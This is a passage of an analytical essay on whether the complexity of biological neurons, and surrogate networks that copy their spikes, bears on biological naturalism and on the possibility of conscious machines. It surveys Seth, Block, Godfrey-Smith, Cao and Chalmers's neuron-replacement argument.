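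Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed biological computationalism in 2025. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* summarises it as the view that the physical and energetic properties of living material are part of the computations that can support consciousness. Dendrites are one of Milinkovic and Aru's main examples, because they combine continuous changes in voltage with sudden spikes and respond to the order of their inputs. Milinkovic says in a talk on his and Aru's *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* that their conditions for consciousness are "at best necessary" and that artificial consciousness may be possible.

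Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, which appeared online in April 2025, makes a more ambitious case that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Seth also argues that life need not be based on carbon. Single neurons are a small part of the article. It describes a neuron as "a complex biological system in and of itself", but by complexity Seth means the cell's constant work to maintain and rebuild itself. The article doesn't discuss dendrites or the 2021 surrogate network. Seth admits that the case is "not watertight" and may be wrong altogether.

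Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, an essay from January 2026, claims that only another biological neuron could seamlessly replace a biological neuron. It also suggests that detailed models of neurons are interesting as hints that something matters beyond Turing computation, the step-by-step, rule-based manipulation of symbols that digital computers perform.

The most sweeping version is Parra's (2025) Effective Altruism Forum post, *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*. Parra borrows the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff's phrase "cartoon neurons" for units that add up inputs and fire. Parra lists processes that these units leave out, including dendritic computation, electric fields and possible quantum effects, and concludes that a functionally equivalent artificial neuron is impossible.

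### What the 2021 result supports

The surrogate network of Beniaguev, Segev and London supports the first premise, because no single artificial unit could copy the simulated cell. *Cellular computation and cognition* also supports it. The paper argues that real neurons far exceed point neurons in computing power and information storage, partly because cells can also process information by regulating their genes.

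But the same result counts against the third premise, at least for spikes. The surrogate, an ordinary digital network of simple units, predicted the cell's spikes well, and Spieler and colleagues later matched it with a far smaller network. Many weighted sums, followed by simple nonlinear steps, can evidently reproduce much of what NMDA receptors and dendritic spikes contribute to a cell's output.

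A more basic problem with using this study against computers is that the neuron the team copied was itself a simulation. A digital computer had already produced all the complexity that the surrogate had to learn, so the study can't show that anything in a neuron is beyond a digital computer. The same is true of Seth's remark about detailed neuron models, which show how much a simple unit omits but also run on digital computers.

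Living neurons contain more than the simulation does, and a defender of the argument could appeal to this, but doing so changes which activity the argument is about. If the extra activity is dendritic computation, there is good evidence for the first premise and against the third. If it is metabolism, the third premise is true, because a computer that simulates metabolism doesn't break down any sugar. Liver cells also metabolise, though, and they have no dendrites, so the number of layers needed to copy a neuron's spikes becomes irrelevant, and the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise.

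The second premise has the least support. The experiments on layer 5 cells suggest that a particular coupling inside neurons matters, rather than complexity in general, and the cerebellum shows that elaborate dendrites aren't enough for consciousness. Published replies to Seth make a similar complaint about the biological features in his article. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes Fleming and Shea as saying that Seth offers no explicit test of whether these features are present only when consciousness is. Matthias Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast minimise free energy, one of the processes that Seth connects with consciousness. Michel also notes that bodies fight infections and regulate their temperature without awareness of doing so.

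These replies show that Seth lacks evidence for biological naturalism, but not that it is false. A necessary condition for consciousness can also be present in things that aren't conscious. Seth does give a reason to connect life with experience, arguing that emotions feel good or bad because they come from the brain's predictions about keeping the body alive. This could explain why animals have the kinds of experience they do, but it is much weaker evidence that something without a living body couldn't have any experience.

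Functionalists can accept the first premise and say that consciousness requires a more detailed computation. The "Neuron Doctrine" holds that spikes are the only brain activity needed to explain cognition. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) suggests that criticism of this doctrine may only limit which algorithms could produce digital consciousness, rather than being an objection to it. *Local processors* treats active dendrites as a source of ideas for better AI. In a comment on Parra's essay, Mitchell Porter, who is sympathetic to quantum theories of mind, says that the hidden complexity of neurons only means that a simulation must be finer-grained.

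Parra answers that "a little more" detail may be a great deal. Parra also argues that if consciousness is a physical substance or field, a simulation that omits finer levels of that field would not be conscious. This second answer doesn't depend on the complexity of neurons, because if consciousness were a physical field, a digital copy of even a very simple neuron would lack it too.

### When function and material are hard to separate

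There are better arguments for a link between consciousness and biology than the number of layers in a surrogate. They differ in whether consciousness would depend on a material, on a way of organising a system, or only on a cost that engineers can't yet afford. Seth distinguishes three kinds of substrate dependence:

| What consciousness would depend on | What a conscious machine would need |
|---|---|
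| Computations that only some materials can perform | The right hardware, possibly brain-like chips, or life if only living things can perform them |
| Functions that aren't computations, such as continuous processes, field effects and precise timing | Any material that can perform those functions, if there is one besides living tissue |
| Properties of living material itself, such as metabolism and self-production | To be alive in some relevant sense, though not necessarily carbon-based |

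Seth is most drawn to the last of these, partly because it is hard to separate what a cell's material does from what it is. He cites research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire spikes to prevent damaging oxygen compounds from building up. These spikes signal to other cells and also help maintain the neuron itself. Seth infers that a perfect silicon replacement for a neuron would need a silicon metabolism.

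Whether a digital unit could replace a neuron depends on what it has to reproduce. Suppose a cell's waste rises by one unit every 100 milliseconds, and the cell fires whenever the waste reaches five units. Each spike clears all five, so the cell fires every half second. A digital unit could fire at exactly the same times by keeping a count in place of the waste, but it wouldn't clear any waste. In a real cell, waste would also depend on the energy supply and recent activity, so an accurate copy would need more variables, but none of them would have to be a chemical.

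If the function includes removing real waste, the digital unit fails because the definition of the function already includes the material. We would still need a reason to think that consciousness requires the chemistry and not just the signals. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) explicitly states that someone who believes in substrate dependence must identify what the substrate does that matters for consciousness.

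The function of non-living hardware can also depend on the particular piece of material it runs on. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay relative to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, which Thompson tried to fix by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

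The properties that Seth considers more distinctive of life may not be unique to it either. One is autopoiesis, in which a system continually regenerates its own components and maintains its own boundary. Schwitzgebel replied that a robot could do this and that desktop computers arguably already do. The robot is the more convincing example, since a desktop computer doesn't rebuild its own chips. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* also argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Seth could accept the robot as alive, because he doesn't limit life to carbon. His view would then allow for conscious machines made entirely of manufactured parts.

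Comparisons with digestion or the weather can't settle whether consciousness depends on biology. Seth says that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet and that simulated digestion digests nothing. In the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a commenter answers that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. Both are right, so the disagreement is about whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. Seth himself says that simulating a brain would guarantee consciousness only if computation is sufficient for consciousness. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* says that a physical difference between a simulation and a biological process isn't enough to show that biology is necessary, because the two could perform a similar function.

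Some critics of computational theories think even living neurons would not be enough for consciousness. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that adding a biological neural network to a computer would not create a genuine mind, because what matters is how a whole system maintains itself through its metabolism. On this view, consciousness depends strongly on life, but a neuron's complexity is poor evidence for that dependence, since even a real neuron would not give the computer this kind of metabolism.

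Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, defends a different version. According to teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, he rejects the idea that two systems could do exactly the same things, internally and externally, and differ in whether they are conscious. On this view, a brain's material matters because it affects how the brain is organised and what it does. Another material could therefore support consciousness if it produced the same activity, although Godfrey-Smith may be right that no ordinary computer produces it.

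### Continuous dynamics and interacting scales

Digital computers work in discrete steps, while voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain change continuously. Seth points out that a digital computer can only approximate a continuous process, and that an algorithm specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take. Defenders of the complexity argument can therefore cite a real physical difference between brains and digital computers.

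The approximation can be very close, however. If a membrane's voltage decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, 36.79% of a disturbance should remain after 10 milliseconds. A computer using the simplest numerical method, with steps of 0.025 milliseconds, gets 36.74%. For a disturbance of 10 millivolts, the error is about 0.005 millivolts, roughly a two-hundredth of the effect of one typical excitatory input, and smaller steps reduce it further.

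Small errors can grow in a network, so a simulated brain might eventually fire different spikes from the original. But living neurons vary from trial to trial, and if consciousness required one exact sequence of voltages, this ordinary noise would disrupt it. For any theory that doesn't require continuity for its own sake, a simulation seems accurate enough if it behaves as the brain might have with slightly different noise.

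*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* accepts that continuous variables may matter to consciousness. If they do, a simulation has to match them, and the same applies to energy flow or continuity in time. A requirement for real continuous change would rule out digital machines but not analogue ones, which represent numbers with continuously varying physical quantities such as voltages. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) argues that researchers should judge analogue and brain-like hardware on its own merits, and that whether biology has features no other material can replicate is an empirical question. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee that a system will differ much from ordinary AI models. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* notes that analogue neural networks share many of those models' strengths and gaps.

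Dung and David Reichert make a related objection to Seth's claim that AI can be conscious only if computational functionalism is true. They argue that some theories reject computational functionalism but still allow conscious AI. Seth's own article describes one such theory, integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. The theory rules out consciousness in conventional AI, but hardware with the right recurrent connections could be conscious, whatever it is made of.

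The argument from interacting scales is subtler. A programmer can predict what software will do without knowing about the transistors, because engineers design computers to keep those levels separate. Brains may have no such separation. Seth discusses a way to test this called informational closure. A higher-level description is closed if lower-level details don't improve predictions of what happens next at the higher level:

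I(X_now ; Y_next | Y_past) = 0

Here Y is the higher-level description, X is the lower-level detail, and I is the extra information that X gives about the next value of Y once we know Y's past.

Because dendrites are active, a single voltage leaves out details that affect the next spike, so the point neuron is often the wrong higher-level description. Other higher-level descriptions may still work. In the simulated layer 5 cell, the voltages in the dendrites depend on the spikes the cell has received, so a long enough record of the spikes entering and leaving the cell already contains the relevant information. The 2021 surrogate made good predictions from a short stretch of that record.

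In a living cell, chemicals, electric fields and energy supply might add information that the spikes don't contain. Lynn's analysis of mouse recordings suggests that they add little at a coarse time scale. Nobody has done the equivalent test for every spike and every chemical in a living neuron.

Milinkovic and Aru think that consciousness may depend on close links between scales. In the talk, Milinkovic describes measurements of how strongly a brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity. The links were generally stronger during wakefulness than under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon or in deep sleep. Ketamine preserved or strengthened the links in some cases, which could fit with reports of vivid dreams after ketamine anaesthesia. But the links were also weaker in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, so the measure may follow wakefulness more closely than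 consciousness.

Such measurements are calculated from patterns of activity, so an accurate simulation would contain the same patterns and get the same score. The results therefore support the view that consciousness depends on a kind of organisation. Milinkovic would object that living systems really have several interacting scales, whereas a computer only represents them. Research in Estonia (2026) describes the same idea as a search for "the right kind of computing matter" instead of the right program. The brain measurements don't test this claim about hardware. Milinkovic suggests that brain-like chips or fluid-based devices might eventually meet the conditions.

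Milinkovic also emphasises energy. Some neurons never fire spikes and instead send graded signals, which can carry more information per second at a lower metabolic cost. A limited energy supply may explain why evolution mixed continuous and discrete signals, but that wouldn't show that another system with the same mixture needs the same energy limits to be conscious.

### When a copy is too slow or too expensive

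Even if a computer can copy a neuron in principle, someone could still argue that copying a whole brain would never be practical. Parra argues that the material a system is made of affects how fast it computes, which in turn affects what it can do. A self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian is not equivalent to one that takes milliseconds. Electric fields spread through the brain almost instantly, so a computer that has to calculate their effects step by step may fall behind.

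A slow simulation could still get the relative timing right inside a simulated world. Parra replies that at a fine enough level of physics, simulating even some simple systems would take longer than the age of the universe. This reply relies on the second premise, that consciousness requires that level of physics, and Parra gives little direct evidence for it. Parra mentions that xenon atoms are less effective as anaesthetics when their nuclei have spin, a quantum property. At most, this suggests that an accurate model of anaesthesia needs another variable. It doesn't show that a model of an ordinary waking brain has to follow every particle.

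Parra's comparison with fluids also helps the other side. Engineers can simulate flowing water without simulating its atoms, although Parra points out that the simulation would fail at extreme temperatures or if someone fired a beam of electrons through the water. But a brain doesn't have to work in those conditions to be conscious, so a simulation of it would only need to be accurate in the narrow range of conditions where brains normally operate.

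The estimated computational resources needed to reproduce a neuron's spikes have already fallen about 1,250-fold between the 2021 surrogate and Spieler and colleagues' Branch-ELM. The reduction came from a better network design, not a new kind of hardware. The resources needed to copy chemical and electrical details that neither network includes are unknown.

Seth makes a different argument, about energy use, based on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". Ordinary software can move from one computer to another because the hardware keeps every 1 and 0 reliable, which takes energy. A mortal computation is tied to the quirks of one device and ends when the device fails. Seth argues that brains use too little energy to be running portable software. This is a plausible reason to think that nobody could copy a mind from one brain to another as easily as a file. It doesn't show that a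 digital computer couldn't carry out an equivalent process using much more energy. Seth accepts that a digital computer could simulate a mortal computation, but says the simulation might be inexact and would perform different computations.

If simulating neurons took too much computing power, conscious computers might never be built. But that would be a limit on engineering, and more efficient hardware could overcome it without being alive. Parra's preferred theory doesn't make consciousness depend on biology either, because it treats the fundamental fields of physics as fields of experience, and those fields also exist outside living cells.

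### Two kinds of biological naturalism

Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* divides biological naturalism into two views. The first is that computers can't achieve some broad ability or form of organisation that consciousness requires. The second is that even a computer with all the right abilities would not be conscious, because it would lack some low-level process. Schwitzgebel suggests reading Godfrey-Smith as holding the first view and John Searle the second, while Ned Block explores both.

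To defend the claim about abilities, a biological naturalist has to name an ability, show that consciousness requires it, and show that computers can't realistically have it. Schwitzgebel argues that if frogs are conscious, the biological naturalist must explain why no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's behaviour and general mental organisation. Computers still have trouble acting in a complex physical world, but Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason why they could never catch up. The leading scientific candidates for what consciousness requires, such as monitoring one's own mental states or integrating large amounts of information, look achievable for computers in principle.

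Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober challenge the claim about low-level processes with an argument about aliens. Intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere in the universe from many different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures made of our materials were conscious. This is a good objection to the view that consciousness requires our exact chemistry. It is less effective against Seth's view, because the aliens would presumably also be alive and maintain their own bodies.

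Schwitzgebel's other objection applies more directly to Seth. If two systems both learn flexibly, talk about themselves, cooperate and pursue long-term goals, but only one is conscious, because of its low-level processes, then consciousness no longer seems to play an important psychological role. Derek Shiller makes a similar objection to Parra. If consciousness consists of quantum effects that don't influence our beliefs about it, it is hard to see how those beliefs could be responses to consciousness. Both objections make the view harder to accept, though neither proves that low-level processes don't matter.

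The complexity of neurons gives little support to either kind of biological naturalism. If consciousness depends on abilities, the surrogate networks suggest that computers can copy at least the part of a neuron's processing that affects its spikes. If consciousness depends on low-level material processes, the difficulty of predicting those spikes is irrelevant.

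## Would a device that copies a neuron's spikes preserve consciousness?

Suppose surgeons replaced the neurons in a person's brain one at a time with chips that did the same job. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argued that the person's experience would stay the same throughout. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) If Chalmers is right, a device that copied a neuron's input-output function well enough could replace the neuron without changing the person's experience. Surrogate networks look like an early attempt at such a device.

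### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers defends a principle of "organisational invariance", according to which two systems have the same experiences if they have the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain, or level of detail. A functional organisation specifies a system's components, the states each component can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on input, but not what the components are made of. Chalmers requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks that the level of whole neurons is probably enough.

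The argument supposes that the principle is false and tries to derive something hard to believe:

1. Suppose that a silicon system, Robot, has the same functional organisation as a conscious person but no experience.
2. We can then imagine a series of brains running from the person to Robot, each with slightly more chips than the last.
3. Each chip does exactly what its neuron did, so the organisation and the behaviour stay the same all the way along.
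4. Experience is there at the start and gone at the end, so it must either vanish suddenly or fade.
5. If it vanishes suddenly, swapping a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience, a kind of jump that no known fundamental law contains.
6. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series has dim experiences while sincerely insisting that they are vivid.
7. Neither is plausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

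The argument depends mostly on the sixth step. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink, and complains of a throbbing headache when he feels only a mild twinge. His case differs from falling asleep, when our abilities and judgements fade along with our experience. It also differs from that of people who go blind but deny it, because their reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as anyone.

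The philosopher John Searle suggested that a patient whose neurons were being replaced with chips would notice the loss but be unable to say so. They would hear their own voice report a red object while they were going blind. Chalmers answered that nothing in the brain could hold the new belief that they were going blind, because the remaining neurons would be doing what they always did and the chips would be doing what the replaced neurons did.

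A second version of the argument covers changes in the kind of experience. Suppose Robot sees blue where the person sees red. If the brain is replaced a tenth at a time, at least one step must make a noticeable difference, because ten changes that are each too small to notice can't lead from red to blue. Now suppose surgeons install a chip version of that tenth alongside the original, with a switch between the two. Each flip would turn red into blue or back again, yet the person would never notice, because everything that controls attention and speech would work as before.

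Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading. But Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain were identical. The set-up guarantees that the person will report no change, whether or not there is one. Both sides predict that report, so it can't favour either of them, although Chalmers says that performing the experiment would produce evidence that is hard to dispute. Ned Block similarly complains that the argument assumes what it should prove.

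This reply creates a problem for critics, though. A commenter in the forum discussion *How to resist the fading qualia argument* points out that introspection is sensitive only to what the brain and its copy have in common. So if the brain is right about being conscious and the copy is wrong, the brain seems to be right by luck. The critics could still be right, but their confidence that they are conscious can't come from the causes that make them say they are.

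### What the chips have to do

Chalmers's chip has tiny converters that receive electrical and chemical signals, and others that produce them. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, a digital connection can take over from the converters between them. If glia play a significant part, the surgeons have to replace them too. The chips must also work at the right speed to be swapped into a living brain.

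Chalmers doesn't need to show that anyone could build such a chip. He says that if silicon can't do what a neuron does, then no silicon system has the same organisation as a brain, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could therefore be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the organisation that consciousness requires. So the argument supports the claim that a device preserves experience if it matches the neuron in every relevant way, but it doesn't establish whether a surrogate network does.

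The network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained in 2021 falls well short:

| What a neuron does | What the 2021 surrogate does |
|---|---|
| Sends spikes | Predicts them approximately |
| Has a changing voltage at the soma | Predicts it approximately |
| Has different voltages in different branches | Gives no output for them |
| Changes its synapses and channels with experience | Keeps the same weights after training |
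| Releases chemicals that affect other cells | Releases nothing and gives no output for them |
| Responds to chemicals from glia, blood and distant neurons | Has inputs only for spikes at synapses |

The surrogate doesn't reproduce even the spikes accurately enough to replace a neuron in a brain. At the threshold the team used, it produced about two spurious spikes for every real one. Better training on the same data can't fix the gaps in the other rows, because the biophysical model that the surrogate copied also leaves out learning and most of the cell's chemistry.

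A device that copies only the spikes at a neuron's soma would miss some of the neuron's output. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, notes that some local dendritic spikes cause the dendrite itself to release neurotransmitter, while rarely if ever affecting the soma. Voltages in the dendritic branches also influence which synapses become stronger, so they can affect later spikes even when they have no effect on the present ones.

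A fixed copy could quickly stop matching the cell. Suppose a cell fires at 25 millivolts above rest, and twenty synapses that are active together each raise its voltage by 1 millivolt. These synapses alone can't make the cell or its copy fire. Now suppose the cell strengthens them by 1% each time they are active while other inputs make it fire. After 23 such pairings, the synapses together produce 25.1 millivolts and can fire the cell by themselves. In the copy they still produce 20 millivolts, so it stays silent. Their input-output functions, which were the same at first, now differ. Cao proposes counting a cell's internal changes among its outputs because they alter how it will respond later.

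An engineer could give the surrogate a rule for adjusting its first-layer weights, but when to adjust them depends on local voltage and calcium, which the surrogate doesn't compute. A replacement that learned like a neuron would have to model more of what happens inside the cell, even if it only had to produce the right spikes over a lifetime.

### Errors that add up

Some objections to replacing neurons with devices concern only how well the devices could copy them. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that small differences would accumulate as more neurons were replaced with chips. The timing of signals would shift by milliseconds, and eventually the person's movements and speech would shift too.

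Consistent timing errors accumulate faster than random ones. Suppose a signal passes through ten devices in a row. If each device is 1 millisecond late, the signal arrives 10 milliseconds late. If each is as likely to be early as late, with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, the errors partly cancel and the typical error at the end is about 3.2 milliseconds. A replacement brain could therefore tolerate random errors better than consistent ones.

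Chalmers's more general answer, as Godfrey-Smith reports it, is that because neurons are noisy, a device only has to give a response that the cell might have produced. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons differ from artificial devices in more than noise, because their normal activity changes how they respond next time, and these changes build up in ways that comparing single responses misses.

That is a good objection to a device with fixed weights, but it is much weaker against a device that also learns. The replaced brain would still drift away from what the original would have done, but two copies of the same living brain would drift apart too. The practical test is whether the replaced brain develops in a way the original could have.

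The amount of computation required is another practical limit. Cao points out that it takes a lot of computation to simulate two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond. If a device had to simulate a neuron molecule by molecule, it might be physically impossible to build one that fits in the available space and runs fast enough. Block has raised similar difficulties, such as transmitters that spread slowly through the fluid between cells, and channels that let many kinds of molecule pass directly from one neuron to the next. But he set them aside and granted that replacement was possible, because his main objection doesn't depend on them.

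### How much alike is alike enough?

Godfrey-Smith's deeper objection is that a system made of a different material can't be a perfect functional duplicate. Two systems can be more or less alike in what they do, and whether they count as the same depends on how closely we look. If a process takes a millisecond longer, the function is slightly different. He concludes that experience could change during gradual replacement, "First a little, then a lot".

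Godfrey-Smith's objection blocks the inference from unchanged organisation to unchanged experience, because the organisation does change. But it does less to make it plausible that experience would fade. If Joe's chips were a millisecond slow and his experience had faded, yet he still judged his headache to be throbbing, a tiny difference in function would accompany a large difference in experience, and Joe would be almost as badly mistaken as before. To avoid that, experience has to change roughly as much as function does, so a very good copy would have very similar experiences. Godfrey-Smith accepts that his objection doesn't show that biological details matter, only that philosophers are free to ask whether they do.

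Cao makes a more constructive case that they might. Cells use the same parts to do many things at once, and Cao argues that in the brain, metabolism and information processing are "inextricably intertwined". When a part has to perform more functions together, fewer materials can perform them all. Philosophers often illustrate functionalism with things that have one clear function, such as a mousetrap, which can use a spring or glue because it only has to catch mice.

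She uses the brain's colour as an example. Being pinkish-grey is not one of the brain's functions, but there may be no set of green materials that could do everything a brain does. In that case, the laws of nature rule out a green duplicate even though colour doesn't matter in itself. They could rule out a silicon duplicate in the same way.

Seth similarly objects that a perfect replacement might also have to clear waste, and so need a metabolism. This is an objection to the idea that a perfect silicon neuron could exist, even in principle, and not to Chalmers's conditional claim about what would follow if one did. Cao says her argument is compatible with organisational invariance. A functionalist could agree with her that only something very like a brain can have a human mind.

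Cao's conclusion depends on how much detail the function includes, and she recognises that a very fine-grained functionalism leads towards what she calls a biologically chauvinistic theory of the mind. She is neutral or even optimistic about copying specific abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's properties matter, but she has doubts about copying everything a brain does in ordinary life. She quotes Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares a brain's functions to the spiral of a tornado, a pattern that persists while the matter in it keeps changing. If consciousness depends on such a pattern, copying every receptor could be unnecessary. Cao is less confident that such patterns exist in a form another material could share.

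### Roles and realisers

Ned Block allows that a machine might copy the computation perfectly and still not be conscious. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025; *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), he distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the physical mechanism that carries it out. For example, fragile things share the role of breaking when struck, but glass has it because of how its molecules are arranged, and cast iron because of tiny cracks. Similarly, gears, relays or transistors can realise the role of adding two numbers.

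Computational functionalists think that consciousness depends on computational role. Block thinks it may depend on the underlying mechanisms, which he calls subcomputational. He told the physicist Sean Carroll in January 2026 that we can judge whether other beings are conscious only by extrapolating from ourselves, either from our computations or from the mechanisms that carry them out. He sees no reason to favour one over the other and gives each a probability of 50%.

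Block makes a point similar to Seth's about rain, that a computer can carry out every computation in a model of freezing without anything turning to ice. He doesn't claim this settles whether consciousness is like freezing in this respect.

He also denies that he is defending substrate dependence, at least in the sense of dependence on a particular material. Neurons use sodium, potassium and calcium, but he thinks other ions, or perhaps even some form of silicon, might support a similar mechanism. He suspects that electrochemical processing may matter, in which the brain keeps converting chemical signals between cells into electrical signals within them, and back again. His view still counts as substrate dependence under the broader definition, which covers mechanisms as well as materials.

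On Block's view, the complexity of a neuron's input-output function does not matter. Removing NMDA currents made the simulated layer 5 cell far easier to copy, but a real neuron without them would still turn chemical signals into electrical ones and back, which is the mechanism Block has in mind. A surrogate with a thousand layers and a perfect AUC would be no closer to having that mechanism than one with seven layers. Block also thinks that some animals with simple nervous systems and poor cognition may have experiences, while far more sophisticated machines may have none.

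Dendrites could still matter on this view if their calcium or NMDA currents were the relevant mechanism. But then the currents themselves would matter, regardless of how many layers an artificial neural network needs to predict their effects.

Block's evidence that electrochemical processing matters is thin, as he admits. He points to comb jellies, which may belong to the earliest branch of the animal family tree and have a partly electrical nervous system without the usual chemical synapses. They didn't give rise to more complex animals, whereas animals with electrochemical nervous systems did. Godfrey-Smith offers a more ordinary explanation, that chemical synapses are easier to modify, which makes learning easier. He also doesn't see why switching between chemical and electrical signals would help explain experience, rather than just being a sensible way to build a brain. The blog post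 *Does consciousness require biology?* similarly asks what problem the missing mechanism would solve and how anyone would know they had found it.

Block's division of the options is also disputed. According to a keynote abstract for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, ESPP (2026), roles and realisers can't be separated in living, conscious beings. This view is closer to that of Cao and Seth, who doubt that any non-living device could take over a neuron's full role. Block's argument is more robust in one respect, because it would still hold if someone invented a device that could.

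### Adding the missing detail

A functionalist can naturally reply that anything the surrogate leaves out should be added. According to *Is the mind a program?*, if glia or the concentration of neurotransmitters affect when neurons fire, a description of the brain based only on spikes has to expand to include them. The same goes for learning rules, branch voltages and nitric oxide. Chalmers already includes glia.

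The reply also applies to Block's realisers. A calcium channel realises part of a neuron's role, but it also has its own role, letting calcium through at certain voltages. *Does consciousness require biology?* concludes that the dispute may be about which layer of function matters. Block answers that if we keep going down through the layers, we eventually reach something that isn't computational, unless the whole physical world is made of information.

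A device could include calcium in two ways: it could store the calcium concentration as a number and update it correctly, or it could contain calcium, or something physically similar, that flows. An ordinary digital computer can only do the first. Functionalists can make a copy respond more like a neuron by adding more numbers, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks the flow itself matters. Parra makes the same distinction about neural networks, arguing that their ability to approximate almost any function doesn't by itself make them a suitable substrate for consciousness.

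Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine would need some of the brain's physical processes. His theory gives an important role to large-scale rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, which come mostly from ions crossing membranes in amounts too small to set off a spike. He cites an experiment on flies that watched two flickering objects and normally attended to the larger one. When the experimenters made the smaller object more attractive by using light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain, a faster natural rhythm in the brain locked on to that object's flicker. This links the rhythms to attention in a brain of about 200,000 neurons, though not directly to experience. Block asked him why flickering electric lights don't then have obvious effects on what we feel, and Godfrey-Smith called it a good question.

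If these rhythms matter, a chip that sends only spikes would leave something out. As chips replaced more of the brain, the surviving neurons would lose the electrical fields that their neighbours used to produce. The chips would have to generate similar fields as long as any neurons remained to respond to them. Once every neuron was gone, a functionalist could replace the fields with digital messages that had the same effects on the other chips, just as Chalmers removes the chemical converters between neighbouring chips. In Chalmers's view, this last step changes nothing that matters to consciousness, but Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious system has to have the rhythms, and this machine would only be modelling them.

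A machine that did have them would need hardware much more like a brain than today's computers are. Godfrey-Smith doesn't think it would have to be alive or use the same materials as animals. So on both his view and Block's, ordinary digital copies would not be conscious, but some other artefacts could be.

### What each side can claim

The choice of grain decides which machines are candidates:

| Grain | What has to match | What could qualify |
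|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the whole system says and does | Even a giant table of stored replies |
| Spikes | When each neuron fires, given its input | A more accurate version of today's surrogates |
| All signals and changes | Spikes, learning, chemical and electrical influences | A much more detailed digital copy, if it runs fast enough |
| Physical mechanism | The ion flows, fields or electrochemical steps themselves | Only hardware with similar processes, whether or not it is alive |

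Few people think behaviour alone is enough for consciousness. Block imagined a machine that holds an hour's conversation by looking up replies that programmers wrote in advance for everything a person might type. The machine would be impossibly large, but it would sound human, and almost nobody would call it conscious. So both sides agree that consciousness depends at least partly on how a system works inside.

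Someone who thinks copying a neuron's spikes is enough to preserve consciousness can treat the neuron's inner complexity as a partly solved engineering problem. But they have to explain why a chemical signal that changes a person's mood over an hour matters only through its effect on spikes. Requiring the device to copy all of the neuron's signals and changes avoids this problem, but it makes the existing surrogates poor evidence that a copy is feasible. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the physical mechanism can reject any digital copy, however accurate. But they can't defend that view by pointing to the mechanism's effects on the rest of the brain, because an accurate copy would have the same effects.

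Arguments about this question can also easily mislead by changing the level of detail partway through. Cao describes how the philosophers Bechtel and Mundale noticed this in comparisons between humans and octopuses. People often describe pain coarsely, so that both species have it, but describe brains in detail, so that the two look completely different. This makes it seem obvious that different physical systems can have the same mental state. But the brains are also alike when described coarsely, and the pains may also differ when described in detail. It is a similar mistake to describe a neuron in molecular detail and a chip only by its spikes, or to call a surrogate equivalent to a neuron because one of its outputs matches.

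A steady pain can feel the same while the timing of spikes varies and the neurons' molecules are replaced, so differences of that size can't matter much to experience. Chalmers argues that if replacing neurons with silicon could change experience, these everyday physical changes might also be changing it constantly without our noticing. But everyday changes, such as the replacement of one potassium ion with another, leave the brain's electrochemical mechanism in place. No conscious brain has ever run without that mechanism, so these changes don't show whether a chip could preserve consciousness without it.

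## Can artificial networks make up for simple units?

A computer doesn't have to replace neurons in a living brain to match what they do. If artificial units differ from neurons only in being simpler, engineers can compensate by using many units for each neuron, as the surrogate networks do, or by building more complex units and using fewer of them.

### The cost of copying a cortex

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Suppose each one got its own surrogate, either the 2021 network or the much smaller Branch-ELM that Spieler and colleagues designed:

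| | 2021 network | Branch-ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters per neuron | 10 million | 8,000 |
| Parameters for 16 billion neurons | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Storage at two bytes each | 320,000 terabytes | 260 terabytes |
| Multiplications per second, in real time | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |

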